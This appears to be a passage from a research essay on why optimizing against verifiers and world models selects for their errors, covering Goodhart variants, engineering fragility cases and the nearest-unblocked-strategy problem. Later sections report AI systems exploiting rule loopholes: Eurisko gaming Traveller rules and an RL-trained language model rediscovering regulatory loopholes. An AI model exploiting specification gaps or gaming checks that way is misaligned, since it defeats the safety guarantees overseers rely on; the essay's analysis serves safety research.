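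A margin affects the two mechanisms differently. Requiring one degree of predicted slack cuts the chance that an unsafe plan gets through from 74% to about 3%, because the prediction now has to be four standard deviations too low. Searching through about 43,000 unsafe plans would bring that chance back to 74%. The improvement also depends on large errors being very rare. If 0.135% of the predictions were badly wrong because someone had entered a closed vent as open, an extra degree would hardly help.

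Smith and Winkler propose remedying the curse by combining each estimate with the decision maker's prior beliefs. In the factory example, suppose that 1,000 unsafe plans and only one safe plan earn 110. The verifier accepts the safe plan and, on average, 1.35 of the unsafe ones. Over many such cases, about 57% of the accepted plans at this profit are unsafe, even though the verifier rejects each unsafe plan with 99.865% probability. A verified plan that is much more profitable than the others therefore deserves extra suspicion. Ben-Haim objects that the remedy needs probability distributions that the decision maker may be unable to obtain.

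### An experiment that separates slack from selection

Both mechanisms predict that optimized solutions will break limits more often than random ones, so comparing the two kinds of solution can't tell the mechanisms apart. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, ran a comparison that can. They trained models to predict whether two simulated chemical plants would make enough product, and an optimizer then looked for the best operating point that each model accepted. They also added a safety margin to the predictions. They call a point covered if the prediction plus the margin is accurate or too pessimistic there, and they sized the margin to cover about 90% of random operating points.

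On random points the margin worked as intended, with coverage between 89.5% and 99% in all 30 runs. At the points the optimizer chose, coverage was below 90% in 26 of the runs and fell as low as 17%. A third group consisted of random points as close to the model's limit as the optimizer's choices. In almost every run, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points lower at the optimizer's choices than in this group, so closeness to the limit can't explain the gap.

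Thind and colleagues then added a penalty that drew the optimizer towards a fixed safe point. As they increased its weight, coverage recovered and reached 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. The loss of coverage therefore came from the pull of the original objective. The experiment used two simulated plants with learned models, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about other systems. It also doesn't show whether the optimizer found lucky errors scattered among ordinary points or moved to a region where the model was wrong throughout.

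### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate those two possibilities in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They build on Garrabrant's earlier classification of the ways a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a goal, fails when someone optimizes it. The table applies their four kinds of failure to the heated factory, where the proxy is the model's predicted temperature.

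| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise in it | Of 1,000 dangerous plans, one passes because of a lucky error |
| Extremal | The proxy's usual relation to the goal fails at extreme values | Engineers tested outputs up to 5, and the plan uses 10 |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal | A plan cools the thermometer instead of the room |
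| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | A supplier who knows the check understates the heater's power |

The optimizer's curse is a case of regressional Goodhart. In the simplest version, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid the effect. It is fairly mild when the optimizer maximizes the proxy itself. The essay *Constructing Goodhart* explains that if the noise is unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice on average, though it turns out less good than it looked.

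This consolation doesn't apply to safety limits. An optimizer that maximizes profit only has to keep the plan just inside the limit, so ordinary noise can make the plan unsafe. If it maximized predicted safety instead, the plan would end up far inside the limit, where being somewhat less safe than predicted would do no harm.

Extremal Goodhart can make further optimization harmful even when only the proxy is being maximized. In Garrabrant's example, a proxy *U* and a goal *V* are normally distributed and positively correlated, except that no point can lie outside a ball around the origin. Someone draws several points and keeps the one with the highest *U*. At first, drawing more points raises both *U* and *V* for the chosen point, but with enough draws it lies close to the outermost point of the ball in the direction of *U*, where *V* is zero.

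For example, suppose *U* and *V* each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the ball has a radius of 5. Points with *U* = 3 then have a *V* of about 2.4 on average. When *U* exceeds about 3.9, the *V* predicted from the correlation would put the point outside the ball. At *U* = 4.99, the predicted *V* is about 4, but only values between −0.32 and 0.32 lie inside the ball. Fewer than one draw in 20,000 has a *U* above 3.9, so a researcher studying a few thousand ordinary points would probably see no sign of the problem.

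Without the ball, *V* would keep rising with *U*, and the extremal effect would disappear. The regressional effect would remain, because points with *U* = 4 would still have an average *V* of only 3.2.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes of the extremal effect. In *model insufficiency*, the model is a simplification that fits well only where people have observed the system. Suppose the real temperature is 20 + 6*x* + 0.03*x*². At outputs up to 5, the heater's model is off by at most 0.75 degrees, which engineers might attribute to noise. At an output of 10, the error is 3 degrees and the room reaches 83. In a *change of regime*, the system itself behaves differently beyond some point. A ventilation fan might shut off at 75 degrees, and no measurement from a cooler room would reveal this.

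Model insufficiency is the clearest reason to expect a world model to be least reliable near a safety limit. People usually run dangerous equipment well below its limits, so most of the data comes from that range. Engineers can avoid this effect by also measuring near the limit. Such measurements help less against regressional effects, because some noise always remains and a wider search finds rarer errors.

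Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization starts to do harm, so developers should limit how hard they optimize general-purpose AI. The argument applies where nobody has characterized the gap between proxy and goal mathematically. A proof that the world model's predicted temperature is never below the true temperature would characterize that gap, but only in one direction.

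### Variables that the specification leaves out

A proxy differs most from a goal when it omits part of the goal entirely. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, writes that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

An optimizer has a reason to move a variable only when that variable trades off against something in its objective. In a factory that burns fuel, for instance, bringing in less fresh air might save money. If the specification limits temperature but not carbon monoxide, the optimizer could keep reducing the fresh air until it reached some other limit.

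Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a formal version of this. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value. A robot maximizes a score that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. If the optimization converges, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum. If one were any higher, the robot could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the score includes.

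Ending at the minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's utility eventually falls below any given level under two further assumptions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and an ignored attribute must be able to fall low enough. In their example, a system that recommends online content optimizes advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores diversity and community well-being. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

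The result depends on optimization continuing to its limit and on the attributes competing with each other. *Constructing Goodhart* gives a reason to expect such competition in practice. People tend to start with improvements that make nothing else worse, so a system they have already tuned can often gain in one respect only by losing in another.

In the same model, optimizing the score does help if the robot keeps every ignored attribute at its current value. A specification could in principle require this, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes.

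### Error rates for ordinary and for chosen policies

Dalrymple and colleagues give their bound of (1 − ε)^*n* in a footnote, as a very simple example of how a guarantee can take the model's own unreliability into account. To see what the bound requires, fix one policy and let *e*ₜ be the chance that the model is wrong at step *t*, given that it was right at every earlier step. The chance that it is right throughout is

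(1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) … (1 − *e*ₙ).

If every *e*ₜ is at most ε for the policy the system will carry out, this product is at least (1 − ε)^*n*, even when the steps aren't independent.

An average over ordinary policies doesn't give such an ε. Suppose engineers find that the model is wrong at 0.1% of the steps that ordinary policies take. The model could be right at every step for 999 policies in 1,000 and wrong at every step for the remaining one. The formula gives about a 90% chance that the model is right throughout 100 steps, but for that one policy the chance is zero. If the chosen policy instead visits situations where the model is wrong 1% of the time, the chance is 37%. The average does limit how common bad policies are, since at most 1% of ordinary policies can have an error rate above 10%. But a search through a million policies could still include 10,000 of these.

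A low error probability for each individual policy is not enough either. In the factory example, each unsafe plan had only a 0.135% chance of passing the safety check, yet the optimizer chose an unsafe plan 74% of the time. The error probability has to be low for the policy that the search chooses. A guarantee that holds for all policies at once would be enough, and a later section describes such guarantees.

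Thind and colleagues prove that, for learned constraints, however high the coverage of random inputs, and for any *p* between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which the optimizer's choice is unsafe with probability *p*. Their construction uses points (*u*, *v*) with both coordinates between 0 and 1. A point is safe if *u* + *v* ≤ 1, but the model ignores *u* and accepts any *v* up to 1, so its error equals *u*. A margin of 0.9 covers 90% of random points and lowers the highest accepted *v* to 0.1. Every objective in the problem rewards a high *v*, so the optimizer always chooses *v* = 0.1. Some objectives also reward a low *u*, which leads to the safe corner (0, 0.1), and the rest reward a high *u*, which leads to the unsafe corner (1, 0.1). The probability of an unsafe choice is therefore the share of objectives that reward a high *u*, which can be set to any *p*.

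The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often. A wrong model does not always lead to harm, because its error may be on the cautious side. Dalrymple and colleagues state their bound as a conditional, and the difficulty is measuring an ε that holds for the chosen policy.

Designers of verified systems still rely on average rates. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) computes a bound on the probability that an AI agent will violate a security policy. The bound depends partly on the failure rate of each tool, such as a program that removes personal data from text. An engineer measures this rate on a representative set of examples. The paper assumes that failures are independent of what an attacker does and leaves testing that assumption to other work. Even without an attacker, an agent that searches for the most profitable permitted action could make a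 tool fail more often than the measured rate, if the inputs on which the tool fails are also the profitable ones.

### If the verifier is sound

All of these arguments depend on the verified set containing an unsafe output. If the verifier is sound, the set contains none. Each of the 1,000 dangerous plans then has zero chance of acceptance, so the chance that at least one is accepted is also zero. A search through a trillion plans would find more profitable ones, and all those the verifier accepted would be safe. Even a solution with no slack is safe, because only an error that understates the danger could put it over the limit, and a sound model makes no such errors.

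If a verified set is sound, its boundary is as safe as its interior by the specification's standard. Someone who feels uneasy about a room at the 80-degree limit either doubts the model, and therefore the set's soundness, or thinks the specification should set a lower limit. Neither problem would come from the optimizer.

The same holds for specifications that permit some risk. If the permitted probability of an accident is one in a million, an optimizer that scores better by taking more risk will probably use the whole allowance, whereas a casually chosen plan might have carried a risk of one in a billion. The optimized plan is then a thousand times as dangerous and still meets the standard. People may have chosen that limit because they assumed few plans would come near it, in which case they set it too high.

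Some systems come close to this ideal within a narrow scope. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a proof about the software that surrounds an AI agent and passes its actions to the outside world. The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represents the AI as a procedure with unspecified contents that may return any action of the permitted type. The verifier must show that the surrounding software blocks forbidden actions whatever the AI returns. The proof does not depend on the AI's abilities or training, so a more capable search is no better at violating the proved property. The paper contrasts this with guarantees based on tested inputs or an assumed distribution of inputs, which selection can defeat.

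The guarantee's weak point is its scope, because it covers only events in the formal model, which excludes the operating system and the hardware. The specification may also permit a sequence of actions that its writers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. An optimizer can still find that sequence, just as it can find the cheap fuel mixture that nobody thought to prohibit.

For a physical system, a designer can aim for soundness by making the world model deliberately pessimistic, but selection still affects how large the error is at the chosen plan. Suppose the model overstates the temperature by 0 to 6 degrees, depending on the plan, and by 3 degrees on average. The limit excludes more of the plans with large overstatements, so the most profitable accepted plan will tend to have a small one. That plan would still be safe, but it would tend to have less hidden protection than the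 average 3 degrees. If the model understated the temperature of a few plans, the search would favour those most of all.

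## What happened to optimized plans and structures in engineering

Engineers have optimized plans and structures under constraints for decades, usually with models that contain best estimates and no allowance for error. Some later changed the numbers in such a model slightly, or added a small flaw to an optimized structure, and calculated whether the solution still met its limits. Their results show how large the effects can be outside invented examples like the heater.

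### Ninety linear programs

NETLIB is a public collection of linear programs that includes models from real applications. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) studied how small data errors would affect the *nominal solution* of 90 of these programs, which is the best solution if the model's numbers are exact.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski first had to guess which coefficients might be wrong. They judged each one by its appearance, as they explain in a later survey, *Robust optimization* (2002). A coefficient of 1 probably expresses the structure of the problem and is exact. A coefficient such as −8.598819 probably describes a machine or a process, and nobody knows such a quantity to seven digits. In inequalities, they therefore treated a coefficient as certain if it equaled a fraction with a denominator of at most 100,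 and as uncertain otherwise. They treated every coefficient in an equality as certain.

The rule is crude, since it counts a measured value of 0.25 as exact and a precise conversion factor as uncertain. But they varied each uncertain coefficient at random by only up to 0.01%, although they thought that only three or four of its digits were likely to be correct. In 13 of the 90 programs, the nominal solution then broke some constraint by more than 50% of that constraint's limit. A plan that had to deliver 100 tonnes and missed by that much would deliver less than 50 tonnes.

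One of the programs, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a weighted sum of 28 variables to be at least 23.4. In the worst case, errors of 0.01% make the nominal solution miss this target by 450%, or about 105. Errors this small can do that only if the sizes of the terms add up to at least a million and the terms nearly cancel. For example, 500,023 − 500,000 is 23, but if the first number is 0.01% too high and the second is 0.01% too low, the true difference is about −77.

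With random, independent errors, the shortfall was at least 150% with a probability of 18%. (The survey prints "at most", but that can't be right for a constraint without slack, because random errors would leave it satisfied about half the time.)

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then looked for solutions that satisfy the constraints for every coefficient within a given range, using a method that a later section explains. Protecting against errors of 0.1%, ten times as large as before, never worsened the objective by more than 1%. So there were solutions almost as good as the nominal ones that didn't depend on such delicate cancellations. The optimizer didn't favor them because, in its model, a 23 left over from two huge numbers is as reliable as any other 23. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski add that the loss is this small only while the uncertainty is fairly small.

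### Structures optimized for one condition

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski saw the same fragility in an antenna, which a later section covers, and in a truss, a framework of thin bars. They chose the bars to make an arm of fixed weight as stiff as possible under one design load. A stray load only 1% as large then deformed the arm 17 times as much, as measured by compliance, the standard gauge of how far a structure gives way. A truss designed to withstand stray loads as well was only 0.2% worse under the design load.

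Stroud, in *Optimization of Composite Structures*, a NASA paper from the early 1980s, explains the cause of a similar failure. Graphite-epoxy is a composite made of thin layers, or plies, of stiff fibres in resin. Designers can choose the direction of the fibres in each ply. Stroud's panel was a flat skin with upright blades along its length. It had to carry a compressive load of 525 kilonewtons per metre of width without buckling, at 111 K below the temperature at which the resin had hardened. An optimizer chose the fibre angle of the skin and seven widths and thicknesses to make the panel as light as possible.

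The optimizer arrived at a fibre angle of 66.2 degrees and a skin only 0.1 mm thick. A layer's fibre angle affects how much it shrinks as it cools. Because the surrounding structure held the panel in place, the cooled skin was under slight tension even when the panel was fully loaded. A skin under tension doesn't need to resist buckling, so the optimizer could remove nearly all of the skin.

Warming of 13 K removed the tension. At 18 K, the panel's calculated buckling load was 20% of the design load. A similar panel with its skin angle fixed at 45 degrees hardly changed over the temperatures that Stroud examined. The main difference was that the optimizer could choose the angle in only one panel, so the comparison is good evidence that the optimization caused the weakness. Stroud notes that a panel with a buckled skin may still carry a much higher load, so the drop to 20% doesn't necessarily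 mean collapse.

The panel failed because the requirements specified only one temperature, not because a number in the model was wrong. The optimizer reduced strength at other temperatures to save weight. Russell describes the same pattern for variables missing from an objective, and in a verified system it would be a gap in the safety specification.

### Several failure modes at the same load

A panel can buckle as a whole in one long wave, or its skin and blades can buckle in short ones. Stroud optimized a composite panel and an aluminium panel for the same load, assuming that both were perfectly straight. At the design load, the composite panel was about to buckle in three modes at once, with half-waves as long as the panel, a quarter as long and a twelfth as long. The aluminium panel was about to buckle in four modes, and several others had buckling loads less than 1% above the design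 load.

Saving weight tends to make different failure modes occur at about the same load. If a panel resists short ripples better than it needs to, the optimizer can often make some part thinner until the ripples become critical too. In Stroud's simple example of a flat laminate, the thickness needed to prevent buckling is lowest with fibres at 45 degrees, while the thickness needed to keep the material from breaking is lowest with fibres at 0 degrees. The laminate has to meet the larger requirement at whatever angle the designer picks. That larger requirement is smallest at the angle where the two are equal, so the lightest laminate is on the verge of failing both ways. If the angle were fixed, one requirement would usually determine the thickness. Extra design variables therefore give the optimizer more ways to make failure modes coincide.

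When failure modes coincide, several limits have no slack. If there are four such limits, and their errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, all four hold only one time in 16. Failure modes can also reinforce each other. A panel with a slight bow bends under load, which adds compression in some places and can start local ripples there. In Stroud's calculations, a bow of 0.3% of the panel's length, or about 2.3 mm, cut the buckling load by up to 45%.

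In the 1970s, the engineer J. M. T. Thompson gave a general warning about optimized structures in *Dangers of Structural Optimization*. Thompson argued that optimizing an idealized, flawless structure tends to make its failure modes coincide, and that these modes then interact, making the real structure very sensitive to small flaws. Flaws left out of the model would therefore do unusually great damage at the optimum.

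Cohen (1971), in *Imperfection Sensitivity of Optimum Structural Designs for a Mars Entry Capsule*, calculated such losses for six optimized designs of a shell to protect a spacecraft entering the Martian atmosphere. Three were sandwich designs, with a light core between two thin faces, and three were thin skins with stiffening rings. The table gives each design's safety factor, which is its buckling load divided by the greatest load expected during entry. The flawed shells have surface slopes with a root-mean-square deviation from the ideal of 5 milliradians, or about 0.3 degrees. The *knockdown factor* is the fraction of the perfect shell's buckling load that the flawed shell can still bear.

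| Design | Safety factor, perfect shell | Safety factor, flawed shell | Knockdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120° sandwich cone | 2.2 | 1.92 | 0.88 |
| 140° sandwich cone | 1.9 | 1.58 | 0.82 |
| 60° sandwich dish | 2.1 | 1.48 | 0.72 |
| Tension shell OA.65 | 2.2 | 1.46 | 0.66 |
| 120° ring-stiffened cone | 2.1 | 1.29 | 0.62 |
| Tension shell OA.833 | 2.2 | 1.24 | 0.57 |

All six flawed shells would still have survived the expected load, because the designers had started with a safety factor of about 2. Only the two sandwich cones kept a margin of at least 50%. More accurate manufacturing would have helped, but halving the flaws in the ring-stiffened cone cut its loss of strength by less than half, from 38% to 23%.

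Accounting for flaws also changed which design was lightest. As originally designed, the 120-degree ring-stiffened cone weighed 559 pounds and the sandwich cone of the same angle weighed 585. When Cohen adjusted both to have a safety factor of 1.58 with flaws, the ring-stiffened cone weighed 600 pounds and the sandwich cone 561. Cohen mentions earlier studies in which most ways of raising a shell's buckling load without adding weight also made it more sensitive to flaws.

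These figures are weaker evidence for Thompson's argument than they may appear. Cohen calculated each buckling mode separately and left out the interactions that Thompson considered dangerous, so the real losses could be larger. Many thin shells, such as the plain circular cylinder, are also highly sensitive to flaws even when nobody has optimized them.

### Shells optimized with their flaws

Stroud's remedy was to include flaws and unusual conditions in the design problem from the start. Ning (2015) did this in *Imperfection Insensitive Thin Shells*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, for carbon-fibre cylinders under compression. The cylinders were 70 mm long and 70 mm across, with walls 0.18 mm thick. An evolutionary search made the walls wavy by moving points on the circular cross-section in or out by up to 1.5 mm.

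For every candidate, Ning calculated three buckling loads: one for the perfect shell, one with a flaw added inwards, and one with the same flaw added outwards. The flaw was as deep as the wall is thick and had the shape in which the perfect shell would first buckle. The search maximized the lowest of the three loads, so a design that was strong only when perfect scored badly.

In the simulations, a flaw reduced the buckling load of a plain circular cylinder from 4.15 to 1.14 kilonewtons, a knockdown factor of 0.274. The best wavy shell's load fell only from 14.98 to 14.90 kilonewtons, a factor of 0.994. Even without flaws, the wavy shell was stronger than the circular cylinder, mainly because its tighter curves resist buckling better. When Ning doubled the flaw, the wavy shell's factor was still 0.979.

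Ning also built and crushed some of the shells, the only physical test among the studies here. Three wavy shells failed at 11.3 to 11.7 kilonewtons, somewhat above the 10.4 predicted for a perfect shell of that design. Two circular cylinders reached only 59% and 50% of the load predicted for a perfect cylinder, even though their flaws were smaller than those of the wavy shells.

These results show that optimization does not necessarily make structures fragile. Thompson's warning still applies to optimizing a model that omits flaws, and the wavy shells had a similar weakness. When Ning kept the best cross-section but doubled the shell's length, the knockdown factor fell to 0.708. A new search at the greater length brought it back to 0.993. The first search had made the shell insensitive to flaws at the length it was given, much as Stroud's had made a structure strong at one temperature.

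### Back-off in chemical plants

According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, a chemical plant's most profitable steady state generally lies where several constraints meet. But temperatures and flows fluctuate, so a plant run exactly at its limits would keep crossing them. Operators therefore aim some distance inside the limits, and engineers call this distance the *back-off*.

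Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad (2014), in *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes*, calculate how far inside its limits a plant should operate. They model the plant's fluctuations as an ellipsoid around the operating point and move the point just far enough inside for the whole ellipsoid to fit within the limits. For a 95% confidence level, the ellipsoid extends two standard deviations from the centre.

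If the heated factory's temperature fluctuated with a standard deviation of one degree, for instance, the operator would aim for 78 degrees instead of 80. The multiplier was 10/6 per degree, so this two-degree back-off would reduce the profit of 100 by about 3.3. A better thermostat that halved the fluctuations would also halve this loss. Nabil and colleagues therefore choose the controller and the back-off together. Their calculation assumes that random disturbances of known size are the only source of uncertainty, so it doesn't protect against errors in the model, though they list modelling errors among the reasons why plants break their limits.

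Jagtap, Kaistha and Skogestad (2011), in *Plantwide Control for Economic Optimum Operation of a Recycle Process*, study a simulated plant with a reactor and two distillation columns that turns two raw materials into a product and an unwanted by-product. At a feed of 70 kilomoles per hour of the first material, the optimum has one active constraint, the reactor's volume. At 100, the first column's heating capacity is also active, and at 170, so is the reactor's temperature limit. The plant can process up to 188.7, where a fourth constraint becomes active, but profit peaks at about $4.38 million a year at a feed of 182.1, because by-product formation rises too fast beyond that.

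Jagtap and colleagues then compared four control systems by how much back-off each needed to keep the plant within its hard limits under a worst-case disturbance. The best one adjusted the plant's throughput at a point close to whichever constraint would become active next. The traditional practice of fixing the throughput at the feed required more back-off and had the highest economic loss, up to about 7%. The loss from backing off thus depended considerably on how well the plant could control the variables at their limits.

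### What carries over to verified outputs

A verifier could have certified most of these fragile solutions. The nominal solution of PILOT4 satisfies the constraints as written, and Stroud's panel carries its load at the specified temperature. The proofs would have been correct, but no one claimed that the models were sound. NETLIB's coefficients appear to be best estimates, which can be wrong in either direction, and the calculations for perfect shells left out a cause of weakness that every real shell has.

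A verifier with a sound model would have rejected any design that such errors or flaws could make unsafe. The engineering evidence is therefore relevant to guaranteed safe AI only where its world models use best estimates or idealizations instead of bounds, or where the specification leaves something out, as Stroud's did.

The size of a model's error is a poor guide to the harm it can do to an optimized solution. Almost any reviewer would accept an accuracy of 0.01%, yet in PILOT4 errors that small allowed a violation of 450%. A simple precaution from engineering also applies to verified outputs. Before anyone uses an output, its designers can vary the uncertain numbers slightly and check whether it would still pass. This can reveal dependence on delicate cancellations, but not a risk that the model omits.

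The studies provide less evidence about how often verified outputs would be fragile. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski checked a whole collection of 90 programs, and in 77 of them no violation exceeded 50%. Stroud, by contrast, chose examples to illustrate a danger, so the share of optimized panels that behave this way is unknown.

Protecting against errors worsened the optimized result by at most 1% in the linear programs and by 0.2% for the truss, which is encouraging for designers who want to replace estimates with bounds. But those bounds were narrow, and the engineers knew what kinds of error to expect. Shell designers, for example, can measure the flaws their factories produce. If a world model has to predict how people will respond to an AI system's plan, the plausible range of error may be far wider than 0.1%, and there may be no comparable record of past errors.

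Chemical plants have a further advantage because their operators constantly measure temperatures and flows and can increase the back-off when a variable gets too close to its limit. A power grid under AI control could work the same way. Nobody can adjust the safety margin of a DNA sequence after a laboratory has made and shipped it, so the margin has to be right before anyone sees the result.

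## Why banning one strategy leads to a similar one

If a verified system produces a harmful plan, its designers can forbid that plan by adding a clause to the safety specification, which removes a piece from the verified set. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why this may not help much. If an AI rates plan *X* highest and its programmers add a penalty meant to exclude *X*, its next choice may be a very similar plan, *X*′, that avoids the penalty. This *X*′ is the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

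Yudkowsky considers an early proposal to give an AI the goal of producing happiness. Suppose the AI plans to give everyone heroin. If the programmers forbid heroin, the best remaining plan uses another opiate. If they forbid all drugs, the AI turns to electrodes in the brain. If they then forbid surgery, it looks for a gene therapy that makes the brain produce its own opiates. Each new plan avoids the latest ban but still acts directly on the brain, which is what made heroin score so well.

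Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why a ban tends to leave harmful plans that still score highly. The AI attempted the banned behaviour because it scored highly, so similar behaviours probably score highly too. They may also be just as dangerous, but only if the ban misses some of the harmful variants.

### Where the optimum goes after a ban

Suppose the objective *f* is concave and the permitted set was convex before the ban. Let *q* be the old optimum, and let the banned region contain *q* and every equally good plan, but not its own edge. Then any new optimum lies on that edge, whatever the region's shape. This holds for the same reason that a concave objective leaves no slack in a safety limit. Every other plan on the straight line from a permitted plan *p* to *q* is better than *p*. If *p* isn't on the edge, the line reaches the edge at a plan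 that is still permitted and better than *p*, so *p* can't be the new optimum.

The new optimum is the best plan on the edge of the ban, which is the nearest to the old optimum in score but not always in distance. If profit is 1,000 − 100*x*² − *y*² and the ban covers every plan with *x* between −1 and 1 and *y* between −5 and 5, the closest permitted plans are one unit from the old optimum and earn 900. The optimizer moves five units along *y* and earns 975.

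A factory's ventilation fan shows what happens over several bans. When the fan runs at *x* hundred revolutions per minute, the factory earns 100 − (*x* − 6)², so it earns the most when *x* is 6. At any value of *x* strictly between 4.5 and 8, the fan shakes the air ducts until they crack, but nobody knows this in advance. Each time the ducts crack, the engineers ban a range of speeds around the one that caused it, but the end points of the range stay allowed.

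| Banned speeds | Best permitted speed | Profit | Ducts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 100 | Crack |
| 5 to 6.5 | 6.5 | 99.75 | Crack |
| 5 to 7.5 | 5 | 99 | Crack |
| 4 to 7.5 | 7.5 | 97.75 | Crack |
| 4 to 8.5 | 4 | 96 | Hold |

After each ban, the optimal speed is at one end of the banned range. The first three bans together cost the factory 2.25 in profit and prevent no damage. The fourth prevents the damage because the banned range now covers all the harmful speeds.

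If the objective has several peaks, a ban may send the optimizer to a distant one. Suppose the factory could also earn 98 at a speed of 12. After the third ban, the best permitted speed near the old peak earns 97.75, so the optimizer jumps to 12. Whether the ducts hold at 12 does not depend on what happened near 6. However, if profit never changes by more than *L* per unit of distance, and a permitted plan lies within a distance *d* of the old optimum, the new optimum is at most *Ld* worse than the old one. After a narrow ban, the optimizer will therefore jump to a distant peak only if that peak is almost as high as the first.

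A weak search may also miss the best remaining plan. El Maghri and Sellak (2025), in *ε-optimality in reverse convex optimization*, study problems of this kind, where a constraint cuts a convex region out of the permitted set. They note that the cut can split the set into disconnected pieces, so a solution better than all its neighbours may not be the best overall. After the second ban, for instance, a search moving up from 6.5 in small steps would settle at 7.5 and never find the more profitable speed of 5.

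Four bans were enough for the fan because it has only one setting. With more settings, the optimum can lie on the edges of several banned regions at once. *The discrete moment problem with nonconvex shape constraints* (2017) proves that, for a class of problems with *n* variables and several convex regions cut out, some optimal solution lies on the edges of at least *n* of those regions.

The number of bans needed can also grow exponentially with the number of settings in a plan. Suppose the harmful plans fill a ball in *d* dimensions, one for each setting, and all of them are more profitable than any safe plan. If each ban removes a ball half as wide, it covers at most 1/2ᵈ of the harmful volume, so the engineers need at least 2ᵈ bans. That is two for a single setting, 1,024 for ten settings and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. With many settings, banning harmful plans is practical only if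 each ban covers a whole class of them.

### Learning a general patch

Armstrong proposes having the AI learn a general patch from a series of specific ones. Programmers who have banned heroin, then other opiates, then electrodes would presumably object to gene therapy for the same reason. A system that had learned that reason could rule out gene therapy before anyone asked it to.

The fan example shows the limits of learning a ban from examples. Suppose the engineers have seen the ducts crack at 5, 6 and 6.5, and a learning algorithm infers the harmful range from these cases. If it bans everything between 4.5 and 7, the optimizer chooses 7, where the ducts crack again. If it bans everything within two units of 6, the optimizer chooses 4 or 8, and both are safe. The three examples fit either rule. Learning has reduced the number of bans, but the optimizer still chooses the most profitable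 point on the edge of the banned region, and the ducts crack if the region is too small there. The search can therefore select errors in the learned rule, as it can with other models.

Each failure supplies a new example exactly where the learned boundary was wrong, which is some reason for optimism. Li and colleagues used a similar loop when they retrained their networks on counterexamples until a solver found no more. But their solver could find the mistakes before any controller ran. When only people can recognize a harm, someone has to notice each failure, preferably before the plan is carried out.

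A related method, from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), corrects the objective instead of adding bans. The paper calls two reward functions *hackable* relative to a set of policies if switching from one of those policies to another can raise the first reward and lower the second. It proves that the repaired reward and the true one are not hackable relative to a set of only two policies, the one that is optimal for the repaired reward and a reference policy. This rules out an optimized policy that scores better than the reference on the repaired reward but worse on the true one. The proof doesn't show that the optimized policy is safe if the reference policy is unsafe.

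### Rules that changed in response

The best-known case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of one trillion credits. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that each ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. The game's designers had calculated with linear programming that about 20 huge ships would be best, and most entrants brought something similar. Eurisko started from such a fleet and simulated battles between variants. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with small weapons, and it won the tournament easily.

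Many of Eurisko's designs exploited details of the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

The organizers changed the rules for 1982. *Nature of Heuristics II* describes one of the tricks they targeted. Fleets had to keep some ships in the rear as fuel tenders, and Eurisko's fleet used warships as tenders so that they could swap places with damaged ships from the front. The new rules made swapping slower, but Lenat reports that the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole involved a damaged ship sinking itself so that it wouldn't slow down the fleet. Both tricks remove a damaged ship from the line of battle, but the second doesn't require a swap.

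The 1982 fleet as a whole fits the argument less well. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour at all, nearly the opposite of the year before, so it looks more like a jump to a second peak than a step to the edge of a ban. But Eurisko had also learned a more abstract rule, that nearly extreme designs tend to win in this game, and it still applied after the rules changed. Lenat told Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, that the organizers announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, which would not have been enough time for Eurisko in its first year. Eurisko won again. The organizers then told Lenat that another victory would end the tournaments, and he stopped entering.

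Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results every morning, deleting bad rules and rewarding good ones. He credited himself with 60% of the victory and Eurisko with 40%. The organizers wrote the tournament rules for people to enjoy and had no proof that those rules achieved anything.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested search against rule changes on a larger scale. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations whose later amendments they had removed. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The model proposed strategies, a simulator scored them, and each successful exploit became a written prohibition that later strategies had to obey. On the real regulations, the trained model rediscovered loopholes corresponding to 61% of the removed amendments.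 The same model without training found 43%, although it also received a growing list of prohibitions.

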